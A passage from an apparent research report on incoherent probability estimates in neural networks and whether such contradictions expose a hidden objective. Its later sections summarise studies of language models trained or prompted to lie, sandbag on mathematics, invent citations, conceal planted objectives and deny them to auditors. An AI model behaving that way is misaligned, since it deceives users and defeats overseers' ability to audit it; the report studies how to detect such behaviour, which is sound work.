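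No generator could use the worst of these orders, because it depends on tokens that are not yet written. It is still a valid test, since a compatible model would give the same total even along an order chosen to score badly. It shows how far apart the scores can be, but more ordinary orders differ less. Kim and colleagues report a text model's validation loss as 3.171 nats for left to right, 3.212 for orders close to it and 3.245 for random orders. The 0.074 gap between left-to-right and random orders nearly matches the 0.072 that Turok and colleagues found between left-to-right scoring and the random-order bound at their largest training budget. Over 128 tokens, a gap of 0.074 nats per token adds up to a factor of about 13,000 in probability.

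Yao's range may also understate how incompatible the model's conditionals are, because LLaDA-2.1-mini processes its blocks strictly from left to right, so the orders differed only within blocks of 32 tokens. All the results come from one checkpoint. Totals for whole texts also don't show where the mismatch occurs. Kim proposes measuring the gap for individual pairs of positions, separately from total correlation and from each order's prediction error, and then testing which of the three best predicts failures in generation. Yao and Turok et al. report totals for whole texts but don't make this comparison.

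### Training on fewer conditionals

If redundancy is part of the problem, a network should do better when it has fewer overlapping conditionals to learn. Shih and colleagues tested this idea in 2022. An any-order model of N variables uses N × 2^(N−1) kinds of one-variable conditional, one for each choice of the variable to predict and the set of visible variables, so a model of four variables uses 32.

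Their method always removes the last variable of a set first, so it computes P(x1, x3) as P(x1) × P(x3 | x1) and never learns P(x1 | x3). This needs only one conditional for each non-empty set of variables, or 15 for four variables. It also trains more often on the conditionals that the expected queries use most. The method achieved the best likelihoods at the time for queries about arbitrary subsets of variables, on text, images and continuous tabular data.

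For ten yes-or-no variables, this method has 29,524 free numbers, compared with 196,830 for a full any-order model and 1,023 for the joint distribution, so some redundancy remains. The method computes each query by a single route, so two orders cannot give different answers. But it still estimates P(x3) separately, and nothing makes that estimate equal the average of P(x3 | x1) weighted by the probabilities of x1. The weather forecast at the start of this report broke the same equation.

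Shih and colleagues argue that a network of limited capacity fits each conditional worse when it must learn too many. Their results support this only indirectly, because their method changes both which conditionals the network learns and how training weights them, and better likelihoods do not necessarily mean smaller order gaps.

Later methods concentrate training on the orders that the model will actually use:

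- Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their Sudoku model along the orders it had learned to prefer, which raised accuracy from 91.8 to 97.5 percent.
- Mohamud and colleagues trained the network and its order-choosing part together. Accuracy on 3-SAT rose from 89.0 to 90.6 percent, but Sudoku accuracy stayed about the same, at 93.5 percent.
- Hong, Lee and Ye (2026), in *Unifying Masked Diffusion Models with Various Generation Orders and Beyond*, learned the order together with the language model from scratch, and obtained lower perplexity than several masked diffusion models with fixed or more restricted orders.

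These gains are further signs that a network spreads its capacity thinly when it trains on every order equally, but they don't show that its answers became more consistent. Extra training on a few orders reduces the error there, but it could widen the gap between those orders and the others if it makes the others worse.

*Diffusion-free Score Matching for Exact Conditional Sampling* learns one function for the whole image, an estimate of how the log-density changes as the pixels change, and derives every conditional from it. The conditionals fit a single joint distribution if the network learns the function exactly. On one dataset, the method filled in missing parts of images better than a model trained separately on masked images, and on another it came close. The paper concludes that models with inconsistent conditionals can still fill in images well, and that a single joint distribution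 matters most when a user needs many answers that agree, as in scientific modelling.

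## The same incoherence in other networks that answer many queries

Masked and any-order text models violate equations that come from probability theory, so the same equations apply to any network that answers many related questions, whether about temperatures, spreadsheets or next year's news. Researchers have checked several families of these networks. Some violations are too small to matter in practice, and others are as large as the contradiction about the valve.

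### Neural processes

A neural process takes a set of known points, called the context, and predicts the values at new ones. Given readings from several weather stations, it might return a mean and a variance for the temperature at any other location. The simplest kind, the conditional neural process, turns each reading into a vector, averages the vectors and computes every prediction from the average. It treats its predictions for different locations as independent given the context.

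The network's behavior is inconsistent with independent predictions. Suppose it predicts the temperatures in towns X and Y from nine readings. If the predictions are independent, learning the temperature in X should not change the forecast for Y. But adding the reading from X to the context changes the average and therefore the forecast for Y.

Robin Young (2026), in *On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes*, measures this shift as the KL divergence between the new forecast for Y and the old one. (This is not the Young who tested masked language models.) Adding a reading to a context of n moves the average 1/(n+1) of the way toward the new reading. The divergence grows with the square of that movement, so it shrinks as 1/(n+1)². If the weights, vectors and standard deviation all have size 1, the divergence is at most 0.5 nats for a context of one reading, 0.02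 for nine and 0.0002 for a hundred. The paper supports this with a proof and simulations that use made-up contexts and formulas, but it doesn't measure the gap in trained networks.

As Robin Young points out, a network that ignored new evidence would have no gap. A coherent model also changes its forecast for Y after a reading from X, because its joint distribution links the two towns. The measure therefore shows that the assumption of independence is false, but not how far the network's updates are from a coherent model's.

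To get linked predictions, users can sample a value for X, add it to the context and then predict Y, but the result depends on the order of the towns. *Incremental Transformer Neural Processes* (2026) measures how much the log-likelihood of the same data varies across random orders, and finds that the variation falls as the context and the set of predicted points grow. *Deep Stochastic Processes via Functional Markov Transition Operators* (2023) points out that, in several later variants, the predictions for one fixed context form a valid random process, but the processes for different contexts are not updates of a single prior. A gambler could exploit this with a Dutch book, a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens.

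### Tabular networks

TabPFN and its successors are neural processes for tables. Developers train a transformer on millions of synthetic tables to predict hidden entries. Given a new table and a row with one missing entry, the network returns a probability distribution for that entry in a single pass. The training target is the Bayesian posterior prediction under the process that generated the synthetic tables. *TabMGP* (2025) notes that TabPFN's architecture prevents the order of the rows from affecting its predictions. The architecture does not similarly guarantee that predictions for different columns are consistent with one another.

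*Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues, 2026) runs two such checks on six of these networks. In an example of the first, a network predicts a wine's quality rating from a table without the color column. It then predicts the rating again for red and for white, and the two predictions are averaged, weighted by the network's own probabilities for the color. The average should match the original prediction, by the same equation that the weather forecast violated. The second check builds the joint distribution of two columns in both orders, and the two results should also match. A network that passes the second check is guaranteed to pass the first, but the reverse is not guaranteed.

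They measure the mismatch by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. All six networks failed both checks on every dataset they were tested on. Averaging the published figures over the ten datasets with categorical targets gives:

| Network | Direct answer against weighted average | One column order against the other |
|---|---|---|
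| TabFM | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| TabPFNv3 | 0.021 | 0.036 |
| TabICLv1 | 0.029 | 0.054 |

Failures on single rows can be much larger than these averages, up to 0.76. With numerical targets, the gaps range from 0.016 to 0.285 on the first check and from about 0.13 to 0.48 on the second. The two ranges are not directly comparable because the second check used a much finer grid, which can only reveal more disagreement.

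Accuracy and consistency were only weakly related. TabDPT learns by predicting each column from the others, so it is trained on both directions of every pair, yet it was among the less consistent networks on the second check. This fits the earlier account of training, because no term in the loss compares the two directions.

Klötergens and colleagues prove that the square of the order mismatch is at most the sum of the two orders' KL divergences from the true distribution. A mismatch of 0.2 therefore means at least one order has an excess loss of 0.02 nats or more.

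The bound concerns the distribution that produced the table, though, not the Bayesian posterior that the network tries to approximate. An exact Bayesian can also fail these checks, because different queries use different columns of the table. Suppose two theories about columns A and B are equally likely. In the first, the columns always agree and are both "yes" 90 percent of the time. In the second, they are independent, with A "yes" 10 percent of the time and B 50 percent. The table has a single row, with "yes" in both columns. Applying Bayes' theorem to column A alone gives a 0.82 chance that the next A is "yes". Predicting B from column B alone, then A given B from both columns, gives 0.74. The difference fades as the table grows, but the measured gaps include both this difference and approximation error. Using different columns would not explain such gaps in a Scientist AI Predictor,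 whose answers should all rest on the same fixed dataset.

A small experiment suggests that order effects can be reduced with little loss of accuracy. In *Arbitrary Conditional Distributions with Energy* (2021), an any-order model was trained further with a penalty on how much its likelihoods varied across ten orders. This made the likelihoods more consistent and barely lowered their average.

### Posterior estimators, flow networks and diffusion scores

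Scientists who work with simulators often train a network to return the posterior over a model's parameters for any data they observe. Rearranging Bayes' theorem gives a test for such a network:

P(data) = P(parameter) × P(data | parameter) / P(parameter | data)

The left side does not mention the parameter, so the right side must be the same for every parameter value. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 80 percent of the time, with equal prior probability, and lands heads once. If a network puts the posterior at 0.5 for each, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.5 for the fair coin and 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8 for the biased one. The correct posteriors, 0.385 and 0.615, give 0.65 both times. *Leveraging Self-Consistency for Data-Efficient Amortized Bayesian Inference* (Schmitt, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) uses the variance of the logarithm of the right side across parameter values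 as an extra training loss, and reports better estimates when training simulations are scarce. If the prior and likelihood are known exactly, zero variance means the posterior is right. If a second network estimates the likelihood, the two networks can agree and both be wrong. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) shows a standard estimator failing on data far from its training set, where its posterior variance collapses to zero. With the extra loss, the estimates stayed accurate well beyond the point where the standard estimator failed.

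A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds an object such as a molecule piece by piece, and should produce each object with probability proportional to a given reward. In one common version, the network estimates the flow through each partial object, the chance of each next piece, and the chance that each piece was the last one added. The flow through a partial object times the chance of a step forward must equal the flow through the resulting object times the chance of the step back. If the network gives 10 × 0.3 = 3 on one side and 4 × 0.5 = 2 on the other, the two sides differ by a factor of 1.5. *Trajectory balance* (2022) describes a training loss that is the square of this factor's logarithm, so training directly reduces the incoherence. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) relates the average of such losses to the error in the distribution of finished objects.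 Low loss on the objects seen in training can still be misleading. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) gives an example of a GFlowNet that samples too often from a region it has learned well and misrepresents other likely regions.

Continuous diffusion models, which generate images and simulate physical systems, learn a score. The score gives the rate at which the log-density changes in each direction at every point. Adding up the true score along any path between two images gives the difference in their log-densities. Changing pixel 1 and then pixel 2 must therefore give the same total as changing them in the opposite order, which is the rectangle test in continuous form. An ordinary score network can output any vector field, including one that is not the score of any density. *Score Shocks* (2026) proves that the true score always passes the test, so any failure is approximation error. *Generative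 diffusion models for lattice field theory* (2026) reports that the failure, measured as the curl of the learned score, is small but not zero. *Diffusion Models for Sampling Near Criticality in Lattice Field Theories* (2026) finds that it is orders of magnitude smaller than for a random field but orders of magnitude above the numerical floor. A small failure can still matter, since *On gauge freedom, conservativity and intrinsic dimensionality estimation in diffusion models* (2024) finds that unrestricted networks misjudge how many dimensions the data vary in, while a network restricted to valid scores gets the number right.

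### Probability judgments of chat models

A chat model can answer almost any question about the world with a probability. As with the prompted Llama models, these probabilities need not satisfy the chain rule.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They combined the answers into eight sums that should equal zero. Two of them are:

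- P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)
- P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

Sums with more positive than negative terms were further from zero, as they are when people answer. A pull toward 0.5 would explain this. If every answer moves one-fifth of the way to 0.5, as in the even-handed error described earlier, it becomes 0.8 times its original value plus 0.1. The added 0.1s cancel in the first sum, which has as many positive as negative terms, but leave 0.1 in the second, which has one more positive term. Larger models' sums were closer to zero, though none reached it.

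In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) wrote ten checks of whether a model's answers to related questions about future events are consistent. They counted a failure when the answers were at least as inconsistent as giving 50 percent to an event and 60 percent to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini failed between 18 and 66 percent of the time, depending on the check and the source of the questions. It failed the check that uses the inspector's equation for the valve 47 percent of the time on questions from forecasting websites and 45 percent on questions based on news articles. It also failed more than half the time when the two questions were rewordings of each other, so some of these failures may come from unstable answers rather than conflicting estimates.

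Among the models Paleka and colleagues tested, more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate, but this depended on the check. On the website questions, failures of P(A) × P(B | A) = P(A and B) correlated at 0.92 with forecasting error. For the valve equation the correlation was 0.20, and on the news questions it was −0.11. They also built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to satisfy a chosen check. It became more consistent on that check, but did not reliably become more consistent on others or more accurate.

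Newer models are still incoherent, but to very different degrees. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock and calculated the profit that a gambler could guarantee by betting against the answers. This profit equals the smallest change to the worst answer that would make the whole set coherent. It ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' accuracy varied far less, with error scores between 0.197 and 0.216.

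The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. For GPT-OSS-120B, irrelevant notes such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" made the answers less coherent, and the worst notes increased the incoherence by an order of magnitude. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt removed nearly all of the incoherence. Averaging repeated answers helped little, because 95 percent of them were identical across five runs.

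How incoherent a model appears also depends on the check. On the English questions in *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 never rated "A and B" as more likely than A, but in a third of cases its probabilities moved in the wrong direction as a "dose" increased. Strict pass-or-fail tests are not very informative, because almost every model fails them. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four inequalities with a tolerance of one part in a hundred million, and no model satisfied all four in more than 0.206 percent of cases.

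The test in *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) comes closest to the Predictor and was designed with it in mind. Each item gives a model records, such as the track records of several news sources that disagree about a factory closure. In separate conversations, the model estimates the chance of closure, the chance that one source is careful, the chance of closure if that source is careful, and the chance of closure if it is careless. The last three estimates together imply a value for the first.

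Potash measured the gap in log-odds. Near a probability of 50 percent, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Some questions appeared in three wordings, which made it possible to estimate how much of the gap persists when the wording changes.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Gaps above 0.5, out of 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 4 |
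| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 26 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 32 |

The persistent gap gives more weight to large failures, so it can exceed the average. It is also uncertain because it comes from only 83 cases. The estimates for Grok, GLM and Opus are statistically compatible with zero.

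GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, and their gaps vary about equally with the wording. But GLM's gaps scatter around zero, so averaging several answers would shrink them, while Gemini's scatter around nonzero values, so averaging would not remove them. The persistent gaps usually had different signs on different questions, so no fixed correction would work. Longer reasoning did not help either. All the models did well when the records stated every probability and the question involved a single source or fault. The gaps were largest when the evidence was verbal and the claim had several linked parts, reaching an average of 0.80 for Haiku. For every model, answers with gaps above 0.5 had 2.2 to 4.8 times the error of answers with gaps of 0.1 or less.

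Chat models are not a clean baseline for incoherence without goals, because their developers train them by reinforcement learning, often to produce answers that people rate highly. Bengio and colleagues argue that this rewards outputs for their effect on the people who judge them, which is one way an unintended goal could arise. A contradiction in a chat model might therefore come from approximation error or from a learned habit of pleasing the user. In the stock experiment, "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" was one of the most disruptive notes, which could reflect such a habit. But an irrelevant mention of a phone battery at 70 percent also made the answers less coherent, which looks more like distraction.

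In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested models that had learned only to predict text. In one example, they measured how the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" changed a model's odds that the speaker's favorite author is Jane Austen and not William Shakespeare. They compared this change with the one Bayes' theorem implies, given the probability the model assigned to that sentence after each author's name. The correlation between actual and implied changes ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 and rose with model size, up to 15 billion parameters. All the models changed their odds less than Bayes' theorem implies. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplied them by about 2.9 on the fitted line. These figures come from the probabilities of sentences, which may differ from the probability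 a model would state if asked, but they show substantial incoherence in language models without any reinforcement learning.

### How well the rates carry over to a Scientist AI Predictor

Tabular networks come closest to the Predictor in how they learn. They approximate a Bayesian posterior by prediction alone, on data that usually contains no record of human goals. But they answer questions about entries in a table, and their error rates do not carry over to questions about chemical plants. The questions chat models answer are most like the Predictor's, and Potash's equation should also connect the Predictor's direct answers to its averages over the Explainer's statements. The text-only models of Imran and colleagues fall in between. They use the right kind of language and have had no reinforcement learning, but they are small by current standards.

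None of these language models had the consistency training that Bengio and colleagues specify for the Predictor, so the Predictor should be more coherent than they are. The penalties on posterior estimators and any-order models worked for the equations they targeted. The forecaster built by Paleka and colleagues gives reason for caution about equations that a penalty doesn't target, although it adjusted finished answers, not the network itself.

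The evidence is thinnest for unlikely events. Potash used only questions whose true answers were between 0.1 and 0.9. Unlikely events matter for the Predictor's guardrail, which blocks an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold, because the probabilities involved will often be small.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) offers some evidence about more extreme answers. It compares two models' probabilities for a statement and for its negation, which should sum to 1. For Jev, a dedicated decision model, the average mismatch fell from 0.64 to 0.24 log-odds as its answers became more confident. For Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model, the average mismatch was largest, at 2.64, where the model was most confident. The paper took Qwen's probabilities from the first token of its reply, and these can be extreme, which inflates differences in log-odds.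 Still, the gap between the 2 percent that the network reported for a leak and the 22 percent that its other answers implied is 2.63 log-odds, about the average mismatch for Qwen's most confident answers.

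## Inconsistency in models that lie or carry a planted objective

None of the models described so far has a known hidden objective. To test whether contradictions reveal one, researchers would need two models that differ only in whether they carry such an objective. They would ask both models the same set of related questions and compare how far each model's answers are from fitting one joint distribution. We found no published experiment of this kind. Several experiments are similar, but they use different notions of consistency, and most test something easier.

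### Looking for truth through consistency

Researchers first used consistency to find what a model represents as true, regardless of its output. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which works on a model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text. They reasoned that activations may encode whether a statement is true even when the output is false, and that few other internal signals would satisfy the laws of probability.

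The method writes out each yes-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the activations for both texts. It subtracts the average activation of each group, so that the last word does not dominate the comparison. It then fits a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into the probability that a text is true. The probe never sees a correct answer. It only minimises this loss:

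(p(Yes) + p(No) − 1)² + min(p(Yes), p(No))²

The first term penalises the probe when its probabilities for a statement and its negation do not sum to 1. The second penalises hedging, because a probe that always returned 0.5 would otherwise score perfectly. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two answers of 0.5 give 0.25.

Across five models and ten datasets, the probe answered an average of 71.2 percent of questions correctly. The models' own outputs, adjusted for bias toward one option, scored 67.2 percent, and a probe trained on the correct answers scored 83.7 percent. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent, so the activations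 still encoded correct answers to some questions that the model got wrong in its output.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. For any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, a probe can return 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" when the property holds, and the reverse when it does not. The two probabilities always sum to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero.

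The proof does not determine which property a probe will find, so Farquhar and colleagues tested probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They asked whether film reviews were positive and ended each prompt with a randomly chosen word, "Banana" or "Shed". Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50 percent, and many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In another test, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes learned Alice's opinion. A simple statistical method with no consistency term made predictions similar to those of contrast-consistent search, which suggests that the consistency term had little effect on what the probes learned.

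The Alice result shows that what a character would say obeys the rule for negations as well as the truth does. The answers of a model with a hidden objective, such as always favouring keeping the chemical plant open, could obey it too. Newer methods still have this problem. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on GSM8K when the data also contained a cue related to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. With a cue based on punctuation, most lost less than 5 points.

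### Follow-up questions after a lie

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, built a lie detector that needs only a model's replies. They counted a false answer as a lie if the model answered the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt. After each suspected lie, they asked 48 fixed yes-no questions unrelated to it, resetting the conversation each time. They fitted a logistic regression to estimate from the 48 replies whether the original answer was a lie, using lies and honest answers from GPT-3.5, which they had instructed to lie or be truthful.

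They reported the AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was close to 1 on new questions, topics and instructions to lie. Without refitting, the detector also had AUCs between 0.94 and 1.00 on four versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned to lie, but between 0.46 and 1.00 on five versions of the smaller LLaMA-7B.

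The 48 questions were of three kinds. Some mentioned lying ("Is it ever wrong to lie?"), some were factual ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?"), and some had no clear answer, including one in an invented language. Pacchiardi and colleagues also fitted a detector to each kind separately, using the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no":

| Test | Questions about lying | Factual | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
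| New datasets | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Lies about one topic only | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Lies told to reach a goal | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| New fine-tuned models | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The factual questions detect lying when a model gives false answers about everything, but they do much worse in the role-plays. In one, GPT-3.5 played a salesperson with a quota to meet, selling a breed of dog prone to illness. It lied about the dogs but still answered unrelated factual questions normally. A hidden objective would probably produce the same pattern, with false answers only where the objective requires them.

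Checking a model's answers to related questions for contradictions may not expose a lie, because the model may extend the false story to those answers. When Pacchiardi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 follow-up questions about its lies, it reaffirmed them in more than 80 percent of cases and never answered yes to "Did you just lie?" Their detector looks for a learned pattern in replies to unrelated questions and does not check for contradictions, which they list as future work.

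The detector's score also correlated at 0.84 to 0.96 with the chance that the model would lie later in the conversation, so an instruction to lie could trigger the detector before the model had said anything false.

### Models trained to hide something

Pacchiardi's detector fails on models trained to keep a secret. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, fine-tuned 13 such models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. One kind believes the user is female, another deliberately underperforms on mathematics questions in English, and a third invents citations in answers about AI safety. All of them reason about the behaviour in their private chain of thought and deny it in their replies.

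Cooney and colleagues refitted each detector for each model and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Chance is 0.5. The medians were:

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Probe on the activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

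Another language model that read the chain of thought reached 0.82 on the trained models. This score is partly an artefact, because Cooney and colleagues had discarded any response whose chain of thought showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, which favours this detector. The first two detectors also did badly when the model was given the secret about the user's gender in a prompt, without any training, so their failure seems to come from the type of lie and not only from the training.

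The honest answers in this experiment came from the same models that lied. For example, a model with a secret about the user's gender also answered questions about the user's age. The comparison therefore tests whether a detector can separate a model's lies from its other answers, not whether it can separate a model with a secret from one without.

One check on these models does resemble the inspector's method. A user asked the model with the female secret to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form shows the speaker's gender. The model used the feminine form, but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. These replies conflict, but an ordinary model would face the same conflict because it also has to choose a form. The secret is detectable because the model's choice leans toward the same gender across many questions. On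 such questions, the models based on the newer Qwen showed the trained gender 78 percent of the time.

Earlier models with planted secrets may not have been lying. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of these models and found little evidence that they held the beliefs they supposedly concealed. One model, which other researchers had trained to treat the user as female, still assumed the user was a man 23 percent of the time. If a model has only learned to recite a false sentence, it has no contrary belief that could show up in its other answers.

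### How audits find planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection of models with planted behaviours. It contains 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

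| The investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat plus continuations of raw text, from many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat plus messages the model writes as if it were the user, from many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat plus replies that begin with words the investigator chose, from many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat plus activations shifted toward honesty | 22.3% |

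None of the tools in the comparison checks a model's answers for contradictions. The investigator could have noticed some in conversation, but the experiment did not measure this. Most of the gains came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The gains largely disappeared on models that had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession.

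Sheshadri and colleagues took the second and third tools from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing exercise on a model with a planted objective. Both tools make the model write in a role other than the assistant's, where its training to conceal the behaviour may not apply. An auditor uses them to look for a disclosure, not to compare the model's answers with each other.

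*Spilling the Beans* (2025) also aims for confession. When asked, models that had been given a hidden objective and told to conceal it denied it every time. After training to report on themselves, they admitted it almost every time, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.98, compared with 0 for the baseline. The method needs only one honest answer from a model, so it does not depend on the model's other answers.

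### Variation between runs

Much of the recent debate about incoherence and misalignment uses "incoherence" in a different sense. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked the same model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into bias, the error of its average answer, and variance, the scatter around that average. Their "error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the total error. It ranges from 0, for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time, to 1, for a model whose mistakes are all inconsistent.

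Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The share of error due to variance rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Larger Qwen3 models had a lower share on easy questions and a somewhat higher share on the hardest, although the latter trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as theory predicts. They conclude that advanced models are more likely to fail erratically, as in industrial accidents, than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal.

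By this measure, a hidden objective should make a model look more consistent, because its errors would be in the same direction in every run. The measure also cannot detect the kind of contradiction the inspector found. If the network always gives 0.02 for the leak and always gives the three supporting answers that imply 0.22, the variance is zero but the contradiction is as large as before. Conversely, a model that answers "leak" in 22 percent of runs and "no leak" in the rest varies a lot, but its probabilities may fit one joint distribution.

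Even as a measure of variation, the ratio is flawed. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) scored invented answers with the published code for multiple-choice questions. A set of nine answers with eight correct scored 1.000, the maximum, while a set with the same wrong answer eight times and the right one once scored 0.125. When the most common answer is correct, the method counts every remaining error as variance, so the ratio can rise just because a model becomes more accurate. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, four other measures of disagreement fell from the smallest to the largest model in all three families tested. These results weaken the finding about scale more than the one about reasoning length, since accuracy was lower on the questions that needed longer reasoning.

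Graham and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison. They wrote 175 questions that a consistent model should always answer the same way, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. They asked a model each question 20 times, and a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, put replies in different groups if one sincere speaker could not have given both. The score is the entropy of the replies across groups, which is 0 if all the replies agree and 0.69 nats if they split evenly between two groups.

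Sixteen ordinary chat models averaged 0.06 nats. The fine-tuned models, all based on GPT-4.1, scored 0.10 to 0.85 nats higher. Models trained to write insecure code or to exploit how a task is graded scored highest. When asked about goals its developers did not intend, the insecure-code model claimed in one run to want "maximum power and influence" and in another to want to make the world a better place.

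Two other results weaken this apparent evidence that misaligned training produces contradictions. Models trained only to give politically slanted answers about economics were also less consistent than GPT-4.1. When Graham and colleagues mixed the slanted answers with an equal number of harmless examples, consistency returned to the baseline. The narrow training therefore seems to explain at least part of the inconsistency, although the mixture may also have weakened the slant. They ran few such trials and do not call the result conclusive. The two least consistent models also became worse at school mathematics, with accuracy falling from 94 percent to 78 and 74 percent.

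A smaller test distinguished contradictions that depend on the situation from those that do not. It used 20 questions, each in three framings, such as a neutral one, one offering a tip and one making a threat. One question asked whether the model would quietly gain computing power or influence, and its framings described the conversation as either a safety evaluation or off the record. A model that concealed an objective from its evaluators should change its answer between those two. But wherever a model's answers varied appreciably, they varied several times more within a single framing than between framings.

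*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) counts a model as deceptive only if its answers change systematically with the context. It classes a model that is always wrong as hallucinating and one whose answers vary without a pattern as guessing. The test includes each question in a direct and a logically reversed form, which cancels any general preference for saying yes. The paper infers deception from the pattern of answers without knowing the model's intent, so it cannot show that a flagged model has an objective.

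### Coherence scores on honest and deceptive answers

One experiment did separate honest from deceptive answers with a score based on joint probability. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), GPT-5 solved groups of about five related mathematics problems, once honestly and once under instructions to write solutions that were "incorrect but convincing". A much weaker model, Qwen3-0.6B, then scored both sets. When it scored the solutions separately, the deceptive ones received higher probabilities than the honest ones. But the honest solutions scored higher on the log-probability of the whole group minus the sum of the log-probabilities of the separate solutions, which measures how much each solution helps to predict the others.

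The comparison is well matched because the same model answered the same problems, but it is weak evidence about hidden objectives. The paper describes the experiment as preliminary, and the model lied because it was prompted to. Each false solution could also be wrong in a different way, whereas an objective that pushed many answers in one direction might make them easier to predict from one another and so raise the score. The experiment had no group of honest mistakes for comparison, so the score may detect error rather than deceit. Potash found that persistent incoherence is a sign of error in models with no planted objective. The probabilities came from the small judge, so the result does not show that GPT-5's own conditionals were less compatible when it deceived.

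The missing experiment is to ask models with a planted objective questions like Potash's. A better control than the original model before fine-tuning would be a model given the same kind and amount of training toward a harmless behaviour, because Graham and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning can produce inconsistency by itself. If the objective causes contradictions, they should be concentrated in questions related to it, and the control should not show the same pattern.

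The experiment could start with the models in *AuditBench*. Those trained on conversations saw 3,000 examples of the planted behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. The same one-to-one mixture restored consistency in the economics models, so these models may be no less consistent than Llama 3.3. But few of the 14 behaviours would lead a model to misstate a probability, so the experiment would also need models trained to understate particular risks, such as a leak at one plant, while answering other questions about risk normally.

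## How far an inconsistency points to a hidden objective

The chemical plant inspector's network puts the chance of a leak at 2 percent, although its other answers imply 22 percent. A network with a hidden objective could contradict itself like this, but so could an ordinary one. The strength of this evidence for a hidden objective depends on how much more often such contradictions occur in networks that have one than in networks that don't.

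### Weighing a contradiction

Bayes' theorem gives the calculation:

odds after = odds before × P(observation | hidden objective) / P(observation | no hidden objective)

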